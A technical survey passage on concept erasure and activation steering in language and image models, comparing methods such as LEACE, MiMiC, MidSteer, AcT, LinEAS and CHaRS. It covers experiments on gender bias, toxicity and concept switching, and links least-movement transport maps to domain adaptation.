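When the covariances must also match, the smallest edit depends on the norm. For example, MiMiC changes the readout $x_1 + x_2$ by $2 + x_1$, which has a mean square of 5. Another linear map reaches the same mean and covariance but changes this readout by only 4.68 in mean square, although it moves the points further overall. So an edit that must match more than the means can no longer minimise the change in every linear readout at once.

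### What the extra movement buys

In return, MiMiC gives a guarantee about distances. Even when two classes have the same mean, activations may cluster by class, so that the nearest neighbours of a woman's activation are mostly those of other women. Singh and colleagues prove that after MiMiC, the average squared distance between two members of the source class equals the average squared distance between a source member and a target member. This holds for any distribution, but only on average, so small neighbourhoods could still be dominated by one class.

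They tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web with labels for gender and for 28 professions. They took final-layer activations from three language models, moved the activations for male biographies towards those for female ones, and trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified it for men and for women. The table gives the root-mean-square of this gap across professions, then the overall accuracy.

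| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.155 / 0.799 | 0.168 / 0.676 | 0.143 / 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 0.797 | 0.093 / 0.670 | 0.133 / 0.795 |
| difference of means | 0.141 / 0.797 | 0.094 / 0.670 | 0.139 / 0.797 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 0.785 | 0.070 / 0.660 | 0.085 / 0.783 |

Matching means barely changed the gap for Llama2-7b, from 0.143 to 0.139, while matching covariances as well reduced it to 0.085. Matching means alone raised profession accuracy to 0.797, and matching both lowered it to 0.783. Across the three models, MiMiC lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. That is a small side effect, but profession accuracy is the only ability the test measured. In a separate test on 1,000 biographies, about 52 per cent of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender after MiMiC, which is the figure expected by chance because 52 per cent of the biographies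 were of men.

Covariances made no such difference in their experiment with tweets, where both edits reduced bias about equally. The classifier predicted sentiment, and the edits moved tweets in Standard American English towards those in African-American English. Accuracy fell only from 75.9 to 75.1 per cent when dialect and sentiment were unrelated. It fell to 63.5 per cent when the tweets had been selected so that 95 per cent of those in African-American English were positive.

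Some of these side effects may be unavoidable, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88 per cent of the images that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Suppose a hospital wants to share the images' activations for diagnosing collapsed lungs but hide who had a tube. If a linear score depends only on the diagnosis, its averages for patients with and without tubes will differ by 0.77 times the gap between its values for the two diagnoses. Linear guardedness requires those averages to be equal. The edit must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave a difference between tube and no-tube patients who share a diagnosis. In the second case, a linear classifier can still find the tube within at least one diagnosis.

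He and colleagues found this remaining signal after LEACE in four vision models tested on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and again in the X-rays. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis but lets them differ overall. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leaked about as little within each diagnosis. Both guarantees are exact only on the data used to fit the edit. The smallest sufficient edit therefore depends on which comparisons the editor wants to neutralise, which can't be determined from the concept labels alone.

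Singh and colleagues also ran an early test of both edits on text generation, using GPT-2 large, a model from 2019. They fitted the edits to comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. At each step of generation, they edited the last hidden layer's activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. For each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and scored them with an automatic classifier.

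| | average worst toxicity per prompt | toxic share | perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| difference of means | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values indicate more fluent writing. Here the larger edit removed more toxicity but reduced fluency more, as the least-movement hypothesis predicts. DExperts, an existing detoxification method, did better than MiMiC on both toxicity and fluency, though Singh and colleagues note that the methods they compared with need either extra training or gradient computations during generation. They suggest that their edits may have done worse because they fitted them to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every token.

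### Switching one concept for another

Erasing and switching turn out to be cases of a single formula, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) derive in *MidSteer*. Suppose an editor wants an image model to draw motorcycles whenever a prompt asks for horses. Let $Z_1$ equal 1 for inputs about horses and 0 for all others, let $Z_2$ do the same for motorcycles, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the activations with these labels. MidSteer requires the edited activations to vary with "horse" as the original ones varied with "motorcycle":

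$$\mathrm{Cov}(s(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2).$$

For a single pair of concepts, the affine edit that achieves this with the least mean squared movement is

$$s(x) = x + \frac{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}c_1}\,(c_2-c_1).$$

The fraction measures how much "horse" a linear detector finds in $x$, and the edit moves $x$ from the horse direction towards the motorcycle direction in proportion to that amount. If there is no target concept, $c_2$ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. If every input is about exactly one of the two concepts, then $c_2 = -c_1$ and the edit subtracts twice as much as LEACE, which swaps the concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues call this case LEACE-Switch.

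To erase a concept, editors often subtract an activation's component along the concept's vector, and to reverse it they subtract the component twice. These are the affine edits that achieve each goal while moving activations least, if the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions.

MidSteer requires less than MiMiC because it constrains only covariances with the labels and does not try to reproduce the target distribution. It also applies one affine formula to every input, so nobody has to decide which inputs to edit. In the image generator SDXL, MidSteer, LEACE-Switch and the common double subtraction all produced motorcycles about equally well on prompts for horses. But LEACE-Switch and double subtraction are two-way swaps, so they also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts that already asked for motorcycles,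 the score for how well the image matched the prompt fell from 70.7 to 53.3 under LEACE-Switch and 52.9 under double subtraction, while it stayed at 70.7 under MidSteer.

Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat. MidSteer lowered the toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, against 0.346 for LEACE-Switch at the same strength, and helpfulness did not change. A score for four unrelated qualities, such as creativity and mathematics, went from 8.46 to 8.48, while the equivalent edit by double subtraction at that strength reduced it to 3.11. But that strength was 5, which moves every activation five times as far as the derived optimum. The experimenters chose it by trying several, although the edit's direction came from the theorem. In a similar test on SDXL, which switched violence to peace, MidSteer at strength 5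 removed the most violence but also changed the images more than either alternative.

### Defeating nonlinear classifiers

Even when the classes have equal means and covariances, a nonlinear classifier may detect the concept from other features of their distributions. To prevent this, the edit must make the activations statistically independent of the concept, so that every class has the same distribution. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase the concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost along the way. They report that less of this information is lost in more capable models, whose activations separate different attributes better.

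*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) defines an ideal eraser as one that gives all classes the same distribution and is invertible within each class, so that anyone who knows the class can recover the original activation. Any such eraser also provides a switch, because applying one class's map and then the inverse of another's turns an activation of the first class into one of the second. Infinitely many erasers meet both conditions, and Saillenfest favours those whose switches are roughly a fixed shift. The method repeatedly rotates the activations and reshapes each coordinate, separately for each class, until every class is close to a standard Gaussian. It assumes that a classifier can identify each input's class almost perfectly.

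LEACE and MiMiC preserve an activation by keeping it close to where it was, whereas MUtE may move it a long way as long as the move is reversible. Saillenfest compared the two approaches by switching gender in the embeddings of 628 short biographies and converting the results back into text. "Overlap" is the BLEU score, which measures the word sequences this text shares with a version in which simple rules swapped the gendered words.

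| | gendered words switched | overlap |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means | 46% | 61.0 |
| MiMiC | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| linear imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

Saillenfest concludes that the small linear edits score well on overlap largely because they do too little. MiMiC changed the opening of one biography from "He received his BA" to "He received her BA". MUtE, the larger intervention, switched both words, but it also moved Mercyhurst College from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented an Eric University. A linear imitation of MUtE switched even more words, so MiMiC's linear form cannot explain why it switched too few. These results give some support to the idea that small edits disturb less, but they also show that an edit can be too small to work.

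When Saillenfest used the switched activations as extra training data for profession classifiers, MUtE and MiMiC both reduced the gender gap from 0.171 to 0.099. Accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent without the extra data to 75.6 per cent with MUtE and 73.3 per cent with MiMiC.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two neural networks instead. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Training penalises errors in rebuilding $x$ and any dependence between $z$ and $c$. They prove that if the decoder always rebuilds $x$ exactly and $z$ is independent of $c$, then $z$ carries as much information about $x$ as any code independent of $c$ can. Such a code can hold at most the information in $x$ that remains once $c$ is known, and $z$ must hold all of it for the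 decoder to rebuild $x$ exactly from $z$ and $c$.

To switch a concept, the editor gives the decoder a different label. Under the same conditions and a further technical one, this changes only the concept. The proof assumes that everything else about the input is independent of the concept, which is false for chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Training is also not guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions. Simulations by Simai and colleagues suggest that the harm is small when the violation of independence is small.

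On the biographies, with BERT, they reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender to about 56 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy on profession remained at about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 61 per cent with profession labels and 56 per cent without them. LEACE left profession accuracy at 79.7 per cent in Singh and colleagues' test, but it prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender.

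Simai and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, away from toxicity. They compared edits at strengths that kept the continuations about equally close to the prompt's topic.

| Edit and strength | toxicity | perplexity | similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| difference of means, 1.5 | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| MiMiC, 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
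| encoder and decoder, 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| MiMiC, 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| encoder and decoder, 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

MiMiC removed more toxicity at half strength than the difference of means did at a strength of 1.5, but its perplexity was slightly higher. The encoder and decoder's training does not penalise movement, yet they produced more fluent text than MiMiC at equal toxicity and topical similarity.

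## What happens when language models are steered with transport maps?

MiMiC needs a covariance matrix wherever it edits a model. In Gemma2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, each matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and an editor usually has only a few hundred sentences to estimate them from. Activation Transport (AcT), the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, needs only two numbers per coordinate, so it is practical to apply at every layer. Several later steering methods build on AcT.

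### From sorted activations to an edit

AcT works with sentence averages and treats every coordinate separately, so each coordinate has $n$ source values and $n$ target values. AcT sorts both lists and pairs the values in order, as the least-movement map on a line does. It then fits a straight line, $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$, to the pairs by least squares:

$$\min_{\omega,\beta} \sum_i \big(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\big)^2.$$

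Here $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest source and target values. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = m_b - \omega m_a$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two means. Write $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ for the deviations from those means. The sum becomes $\sum_i (\tilde b_{(i)} - \omega \tilde a_{(i)})^2$, which is smallest at

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)} \tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}.$$

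The formula printed by Rodríguez and colleagues has the target's sum of squares in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. *Steering by Influence* uses the same regression but divides by the source variance. For the source values −1, 0 and 1 and the target values 1.5, 2 and 2.5, dividing by the source variance gives a slope of 0.5, and the line reproduces the target exactly. The printed formula gives a slope of 2, which sends the three points to 0, 2 and 4.

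The slope also equals $\rho\,\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired values. If the two distributions have the same shape, $\rho$ is 1 and the line is the least-movement map. Otherwise the edited values are less spread out than the target. For the previous section's target, which was 0 or 4 with equal probability, $\rho$ is about 0.8, so the edited values have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations have distributions with a single peak, which makes a straight line a reasonable approximation.

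Treating coordinates separately can also make the edit miss the target distribution. The slopes are never negative, so the combined map is the gradient of a convex function and moves points as little as possible for the distribution it produces. But stretching and shifting each coordinate leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. If two coordinates rise together in the source and move in opposite directions in the target, they will still rise together after the edit.

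AcT fits straight-line maps to sentence averages and applies them to every token. This is consistent because averaging the edited tokens gives the same result as editing the average, which is not true of curved or clustered maps.

An edit at one layer changes what the next layer receives. AcT therefore fits the first layer's lines, runs the sentences again with that edit in place, fits the second layer's lines to the resulting activations, and so on through the layers. Fitting the layers in this order worked better than fitting them all to the unedited model. During generation, AcT applies the lines at the chosen transport strength. When it removes a behaviour, it moves only values within the range of the source examples. The lines can often be merged into the model's weights, in which case the edited model runs no slower.

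### Older methods in the same formula

Rodríguez and colleagues show that most earlier steering methods also replace a coordinate $a$ with $\omega a + \beta$. The last two rows of the table are versions of AcT.

| Method | slope $\omega$ | shift $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1 | difference of means |
| ActAdd | 1 | difference between two contrasting prompts |
| ITI-C | 1 | direction that a linear classifier finds |
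| AurA | below 1 for units that detect toxicity | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | target mean |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | difference of means, layer by layer |
| Linear-AcT | fitted | fitted |

Being special cases of the formula does not make these methods solutions of a transport problem. Det-zero sends every value of a unit to the same point, so it cannot reproduce a target distribution with any spread. ActAdd's shift comes from one pair of prompts and may not move the source mean to the target mean. Only the shift by the difference of means can be a least-movement map from source to target, and only if the two distributions have the same shape.

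### What the fitted slope bought

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ only in the slope, so comparing them shows what Linear-AcT's richer map adds. Rodríguez and colleagues gave each edited model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and used a classifier to label the continuations. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For each method, they report the best kind of layer to edit and the strength that reduced toxicity the most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 1.

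| | toxic, Gemma2-2B | MMLU | toxic, Llama3-8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 4.17% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| AurA | 2.12% | 53.0 | 1.90% | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 52.6 | 1.60% | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 51.6 | 1.38% | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3 | 1.35% | 64.5 |

Both versions of AcT, the mean shift and the linear map, left five or six toxic continuations per thousand on Gemma2-2B. The difference between them was far smaller than the variation between runs of either, so the linear map's slope had no measurable benefit for toxicity. The linear map lowered the MMLU score slightly more than the mean shift did, and it raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 13.98 to 14.79, compared with 14.21 for the mean shift.

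ITI-C's results on Gemma2-2B fit poorly with the least-movement hypothesis. The method takes its direction from a classifier and does not minimise movement towards a target distribution, yet it removed almost as much toxicity as Linear-AcT with less than a third of the loss on MMLU. However, ITI-C needed different strengths on the two models (8 and 3), while both versions of AcT did best at a strength of 1.

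The linear map did a little better at making models truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Rodríguez and colleagues counted how often the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. On Gemma2-2B this rose from 21.1 per cent to 26.0 with the linear map and 25.1 with the mean shift. On Llama3-8B it rose from 25.5 per cent to 33.2 and 32.9. MMLU fell by 1.6 and 1.3 points on the smaller model and by about half a point under both maps on the larger. (The summary by Rodríguez and colleagues on Apple's website describes the linear map's gains as "4.9x and 7.5x", but they are percentage points.)

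The clearest benefit of the slope is that it makes the best strength predictable. To make Gemma2-2B write about a chosen subject, such as football or clouds, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from 700 general sentences to 700 about the subject, for each of seven subjects. With the linear map, the subject appeared most often at a strength of about 1, in 87 per cent of the generated sentences, and the text quickly deteriorated beyond that strength. The mean shift peaked at about 2.5, and ITI-C needed about 5 to do as well as the linear map. The linear map and the mean shift are both versions of AcT, and at strength 1 both bring the average activation to the target mean, so the size of the average shift cannot explain the difference between them. An editor using the linear map may be able to skip the search for a strength, but the experiment gives no reason to expect fewer side effects.

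### Training all the layers together

AcT adapts each layer to the edits before it but not to their consequences further up. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, keep the same straight lines and train all of them at once. Their method, LinEAS, runs the source sentences through the edited model and the target sentences through the original one. At every layer and coordinate it sorts the two sets of values and measures the squared Wasserstein distance between them,

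$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $u$ are the edited source values and $v$ the target values. The loss is the sum of these distances, and gradient descent adjusts every slope and shift to reduce it.

AcT uses transport to choose where each value goes, whereas LinEAS uses it to measure how far the edited distribution still is from the target. At a single layer, the maps $2 + 0.5x$ and $2 - 0.5x$ from the first section would both bring the LinEAS loss to zero, although the second reverses the order of the points. An optional penalty on $|\omega - 1|$ and $|\beta|$ discourages large edits and sets many edits to exactly zero. A further penalty on whole layers concentrates the edits in a few layers.

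With only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and without the penalties, joint training did better than AcT on three of four models. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxicity, followed by the MMLU score.

| | no edit | AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4% / 53.0 | 7.8% / 52.4 | 4.0% / 52.2 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% / 61.0 | 13.9% / 60.1 | 12.7% / 60.0 |
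| Qwen-7B | 25.2% / 74.3 | 16.0% / 73.6 | 15.4% / 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% / 48.3 | 11.1% / 47.7 | 12.1% / 48.1 |

The gain is large on Gemma2-2B and small elsewhere. Fitting took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for AcT. Training the models by reinforcement learning, with the toxicity classifier used in the test as the reward, took 5,940 seconds and reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B only slightly further, to 3.5 per cent.

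In the same experiments, CAA, which adds the difference of means at every layer, cut toxicity on Gemma2-2B to 2.4 per cent but lowered its MMLU score to 26.9, close to guessing. On DeepSeek-7B it raised perplexity above 1,000. Mean-AcT also adds a difference of means, but it lowered the same Gemma model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points. The two methods differ in where they edit, which tokens they average and how many examples they used, but a plausible cause of the gap is that CAA's shifts accumulate. Each layer passes on the shifts from earlier layers, so shifts fitted to the unedited model can add up to far more than the difference between source and target. AcT avoids this by fitting its maps layer by layer.

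The penalties gave the best evidence in this work that a smaller edit does less harm. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues restricted LinEAS to about 1 per cent of the units and toxicity fell just as much, while both Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU improved. "Smaller" here means changing fewer coordinates, which is not the same as moving points a shorter distance.

Another experiment applied pairs of maps one after the other, for example to make Gemma2-2B write about an elephant at night. Single Linear-AcT maps produced their subject in 82 per cent of sentences, compared with 73 per cent for LinEAS without penalties. But with two maps, both subjects appeared in only 1.3 per cent of sentences for Linear-AcT, compared with 16 per cent for LinEAS without penalties and 19 per cent with both penalties. Asking the model for both subjects instead gave 17 per cent. The second map in each pair was fitted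 to activations from general sentences, not to activations that another map had already moved, so larger edits by the first map may have pushed activations further from those the second was fitted to.

### Changing which examples count

All these maps weight every example equally, so a borderline joke counts as much as a vicious threat in a set of toxic comments. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan give more weight to the examples that best express the concept. They score each example with an influence function, which estimates how the model would change if training had put slightly more weight on that example. The score measures how much more the model would favour completing a prompt with the concept over a neutral alternative. Each layer gets its own example weights.

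When the weights are unequal, sorted values no longer pair one to one. A source example with 3 per cent of the total weight fills 3 per cent of the quantile range, and the plan matches it with the part of the target in the same range, splitting examples where necessary. AcT or LinEAS then fits its lines to this plan. For toxicity, Dixon and colleagues weighted the source examples, so the edit starts from a more strongly toxic distribution. A language model judged the continuations.

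| | toxic, Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | toxic, Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 34.4% | 55.0 | 26.8% | 56.2 |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4 | 25.7% | 51.7 |
| AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8 | 17.7% | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0 | 10.1% | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0 | 5.2% | 55.4 |

Weighting removed more toxicity with both methods. It left MMLU unchanged with LinEAS but lowered it by up to 24 points with AcT. The gain was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where weighted LinEAS reduced the toxic share of Gemma's output from 4.1 to 3.4 per cent. When the aim was to induce a subject, weighted AcT made Gemma mention it in 72 per cent of continuations, up from 71 without weighting, but lowered MMLU from 46.6 to 26.7. Leaving the first and last layers unedited weakened the steering and reduced the damage.

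### Facts and diffusion language models

A developer may also want to correct a single fact, such as the name of a head of state, without changing others. Many editing methods work from one prompt, and the edited model often fails on rephrased questions or on consequences of the fact, such as who the new leader's son is. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a distribution of prompts that includes paraphrases and logical implications. It records the last layer's activation for each prompt twice, once with the prompt alone and once with text added before it that makes the model give the new answer. It then fits the full Gaussian map from the first section, with the prompt-only activations as the source and the others as the target.

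SAKE applies the map only if the prompt lies within a threshold distance of the centre of the source prompts. Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on GPT2-XL and Llama 2-7b, and report that it generalised to implications and withstood misleading context better than earlier editing methods. One of those methods was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, which differs from SAKE in both the kind of map and the range of examples used to fit it.

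The test for side effects was to ask the edited models about unrelated facts and check whether the old answers survived. In the first 150 edits of CounterFact, a standard set of altered facts, a larger threshold made more paraphrases produce the new answer but also changed more unrelated answers. This trade-off has little to do with least movement. The threshold protects other facts more than the transport map does, because a prompt outside the threshold does not move at all, while an unrelated prompt inside it gets the whole edit.

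Transport steering also works on diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* describes an affine map that matches means and second moments. The map raised three such models' accuracy at following instructions by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points. This gain does not measure side effects, because following instructions was the behaviour the edit targeted.

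### Different shifts for different clusters

A single line per coordinate cannot send insults one way and threats another. Abdullaev and colleagues designed their method, CHaRS, to do that. It clusters the source and target activations separately and matches the cluster centres with an entropic plan, as in the first section. If source cluster $i$ has centre $a_i$ and share $p_i$, and the plan sends a mass $\pi_{ij}$ from it to the target cluster with centre $b_j$, then the cluster's displacement runs from its centre to its average destination:

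$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j \pi_{ij}\, b_j - a_i.$$

An activation $x$ moves by a weighted average of these displacements, $\sum_i w_i(x)\, D_i$. The weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1 and are higher for clusters that are large and close to $x$. Abdullaev and colleagues derive this formula from the transport problem between two mixtures of Gaussians, assuming for simplicity that matched clusters have the same covariance.

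Averaging each point's destinations turns the plan into a map, but that map may not produce the target distribution. In the first section's example, the best plan sent half of each point's mass left and half right. The average destination is in the middle, where the mass started and where the target has no mass.

### The plan cancels out of the average

In *One Vector or Many?*, Illia Makarov asked what the clusters and the plan add to a plain difference of means. Part of the answer is an identity. Suppose the source has two equal clusters at 0 and 10, with mean 5, and the target has two at 1 and 13, with mean 7. The difference of means is 2.

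| Plan | displacement from 0 | displacement from 10 | average | mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, 10 to 13 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 to 13, 10 to 1 | 13 | −9 | 2 | 125 |
| each split evenly | 7 | −3 | 2 | 29 |

The second plan moves the clusters enormously further than the first, but the average displacement is 2 in every case. To prove this in general, multiply each $D_i$ by the cluster's share and add up:

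$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i \pi_{ij}\Big) b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i = \sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i = m_1 - m_0.$$

The middle step holds because every plan must give target cluster $j$ its full share, $q_j$. The last step holds because the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the overall mean. The result doesn't depend on the plan, so every plan, even a random one, has the same average displacement.

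It follows that the movement of an individual activation differs from the difference of means by

$$\sum_i \big(w_i(x) - p_i\big)\, D_i.$$

If the weights equal the cluster shares, every activation moves by the difference of means, whatever the transport plan. A clustered map can move an activation differently only where its weights differ from those shares.

### Eight tests of equivalence

Makarov found that the transport map in the published CHaRS code for toxicity hardly differs from a shift by the difference of means. The code forms four clusters from the averages of whole comments, then applies the map to single tokens. The four cluster centres lie close together and far from any individual token, so each token is about equally far from all of them. The resulting average movement was within 3 per cent of the difference of means.

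Makarov then ran the authors' code at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, comparing CHaRS with Mean-AcT on 3,000 toxic prompts. To count the two methods as equivalent, Makarov required the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference to fall within margins set before the run, 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity. Simply failing to find a difference would be weak evidence of equivalence, since a small experiment can miss a real one. In the table, negative figures mean that CHaRS scored lower.

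| | toxicity | perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, strength 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to 1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to 0.4) |
| Gemma, strength 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to 3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Granite, strength 0.5 | 3.1% (−0.1 to 6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Granite, strength 1 | 1.2% (−3.1 to 5.7) | 0.2% (−0.6 to 0.9) |

All eight comparisons passed. Abdullaev and colleagues had reported that CHaRS produced fewer toxic continuations than Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B, 0.53 per cent against 0.67. But the spreads of those two results overlap, as Makarov notes, and Rodríguez and colleagues had already measured 0.54 per cent for the plain mean shift. The tests cover toxicity on two small models, and CHaRS may behave differently on larger models or other tasks.

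Makarov's runs also suggest that steering every layer harms performance on ordinary text more than the earlier papers reported. At full strength, perplexity on harmless human-written text rose by 24 to 26 per cent for Gemma and by 12 per cent for Granite. Published increases for the same Gemma model on Wikipedia text were 1.5 to 7.2 per cent. The toxic and harmless examples came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so Wikipedia text may be an unusually easy test for these edits.

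### Thirty-two clusters

The identity also indicates how to build a clustered map that differs from the mean shift. Makarov fitted one to individual tokens, using 32 clusters, a plan that sends each source cluster to about two target clusters, and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters. The map edits a single layer, and the table compares it with the difference of means at the same layer and strength.

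| | toxicity, Gemma | toxicity, Granite |
|---|---|---|
| strength 1 | −4% (not significant) | −6% (not significant) |
| strength 2 | −16% | −29% |
| strength 3 | −39% | −61% |

The transport map outperformed the mean shift only when the edit moved activations well past the target. At strength 1, where a transport map is meant to operate, the two edits were indistinguishable. At strength 3, both removed most of the toxicity, but the transport map left fewer clearly toxic continuations, with 26 of 3,000 rather than 50 on Gemma, and 30 rather than 128 on Granite. The gain also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma, and there only at strength 3.

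At equal strength, the clustered map produced somewhat less fluent text than the mean shift, with perplexity 17 per cent higher on Granite at strength 3. It also did slightly more damage on harmless prompts, raising perplexity by 25 per cent on Gemma and 37 per cent on Granite, compared with 23 and 28 per cent for the mean shift. But the mean shift needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity as the clustered map. At equal toxicity, the clustered map's perplexity was 7 per cent lower on Gemma and 12.5 per cent lower on Granite. For very strong suppression, the clustered map therefore harms fluency less, at least as measured by perplexity.

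It is unclear why the transport map works. It may help that the map moves different tokens differently, but much of the gain may come from a better single direction. To test this, Makarov built a control from the same clusters and plan but with almost constant weights that ignored cluster size, so that it pushed every token in nearly the same direction, slightly off the difference of means. This control also left about 30 per cent less toxicity than the mean shift at strength 3. On Gemma, the 32-cluster map removed no more toxicity than the control, though its output was more fluent. On Granite, the map removed significantly more toxicity than the control.

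The plan clearly matters once the weights are selective. With the stronger entropic penalty of the CHaRS code, the same 32-cluster map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. A strong penalty spreads every source cluster over nearly all the targets, as in the last row of the table with 0 and 10. Every displacement then points towards the overall target mean, and the sideways part of a typical token's movement roughly doubles. The average displacement stays the same, so unnecessary movement seems to have ruined the output. However, the plan also misses the target distribution because it pulls all the clusters towards a single point, and Makarov did not test whether this or the extra movement broke the text. Nor did Makarov try another sharp pairing, such as sending each toxic cluster to its nearest harmless one, so these experiments do not show whether the map needs optimal transport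 or just a plan that keeps the clusters apart.

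## What does domain adaptation show about when least movement picks the wrong match?

Nobody knows exactly which harmless activation should replace the activation for a given insult, so steering experiments can detect a wrong match only indirectly, through worse text or lower exam scores. Domain adaptation, an older use of transport maps, allows a direct check. It uses labelled data from one setting to help classify unlabelled data from another. For example, a team might have an online shop's photographs, labelled by the object they show, and want to recognise the same kinds of object in webcam pictures. A classifier trained on the shop's photographs does badly on the webcam pictures because the lighting, background and camera differ. The shop's photographs are a sample from the source distribution, and the webcam pictures are a sample from the target distribution. Researchers hide the target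 labels while they fit the map, then use them to check whether it matched mugs in the shop's photographs with mugs in the webcam pictures.

### Carrying the labels along

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, compute the least-movement plan between the source points and the target points. They move each labelled source point to the average of its destinations and train a classifier on the moved points, which keep their old labels. The classifier should then suit the target, because its training points lie where the target points lie.

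This works only if source points land among target points of their own class. Courty and colleagues assume that some unknown transformation, such as a change of camera, turned the source into the target without changing what each point shows. Countless maps could do this, so they choose the one that moves the points least. Steering uses least movement to choose a change to make, whereas here it is a guess about a change that has already happened, and the guess can be wrong.

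They prove that least movement picks the right match in one case. Take $n$ distinct source points, each with weight $1/n$, and suppose the drift turned every $x_i$ into $Ax_i + b$, where $b$ is a fixed vector and $A$ is a symmetric, strictly positive definite matrix. Then, under squared cost, the least-movement map sends every $x_i$ to exactly $Ax_i + b$.

The reason is short. Any other one-to-one matching sends some points $x_i$ to the image of a different point, $x_{\sigma(i)}$. Multiplying out the squares shows that its total cost exceeds that of the correct matching by

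$$\sum_i (x_i - x_{\sigma(i)})^\top A\,(x_i - x_{\sigma(i)}),$$

which is positive whenever any point goes to the wrong place. The condition on $A$ is Brenier's condition for linear maps, so the theorem does not cover drifts that rotate or reflect the cloud.

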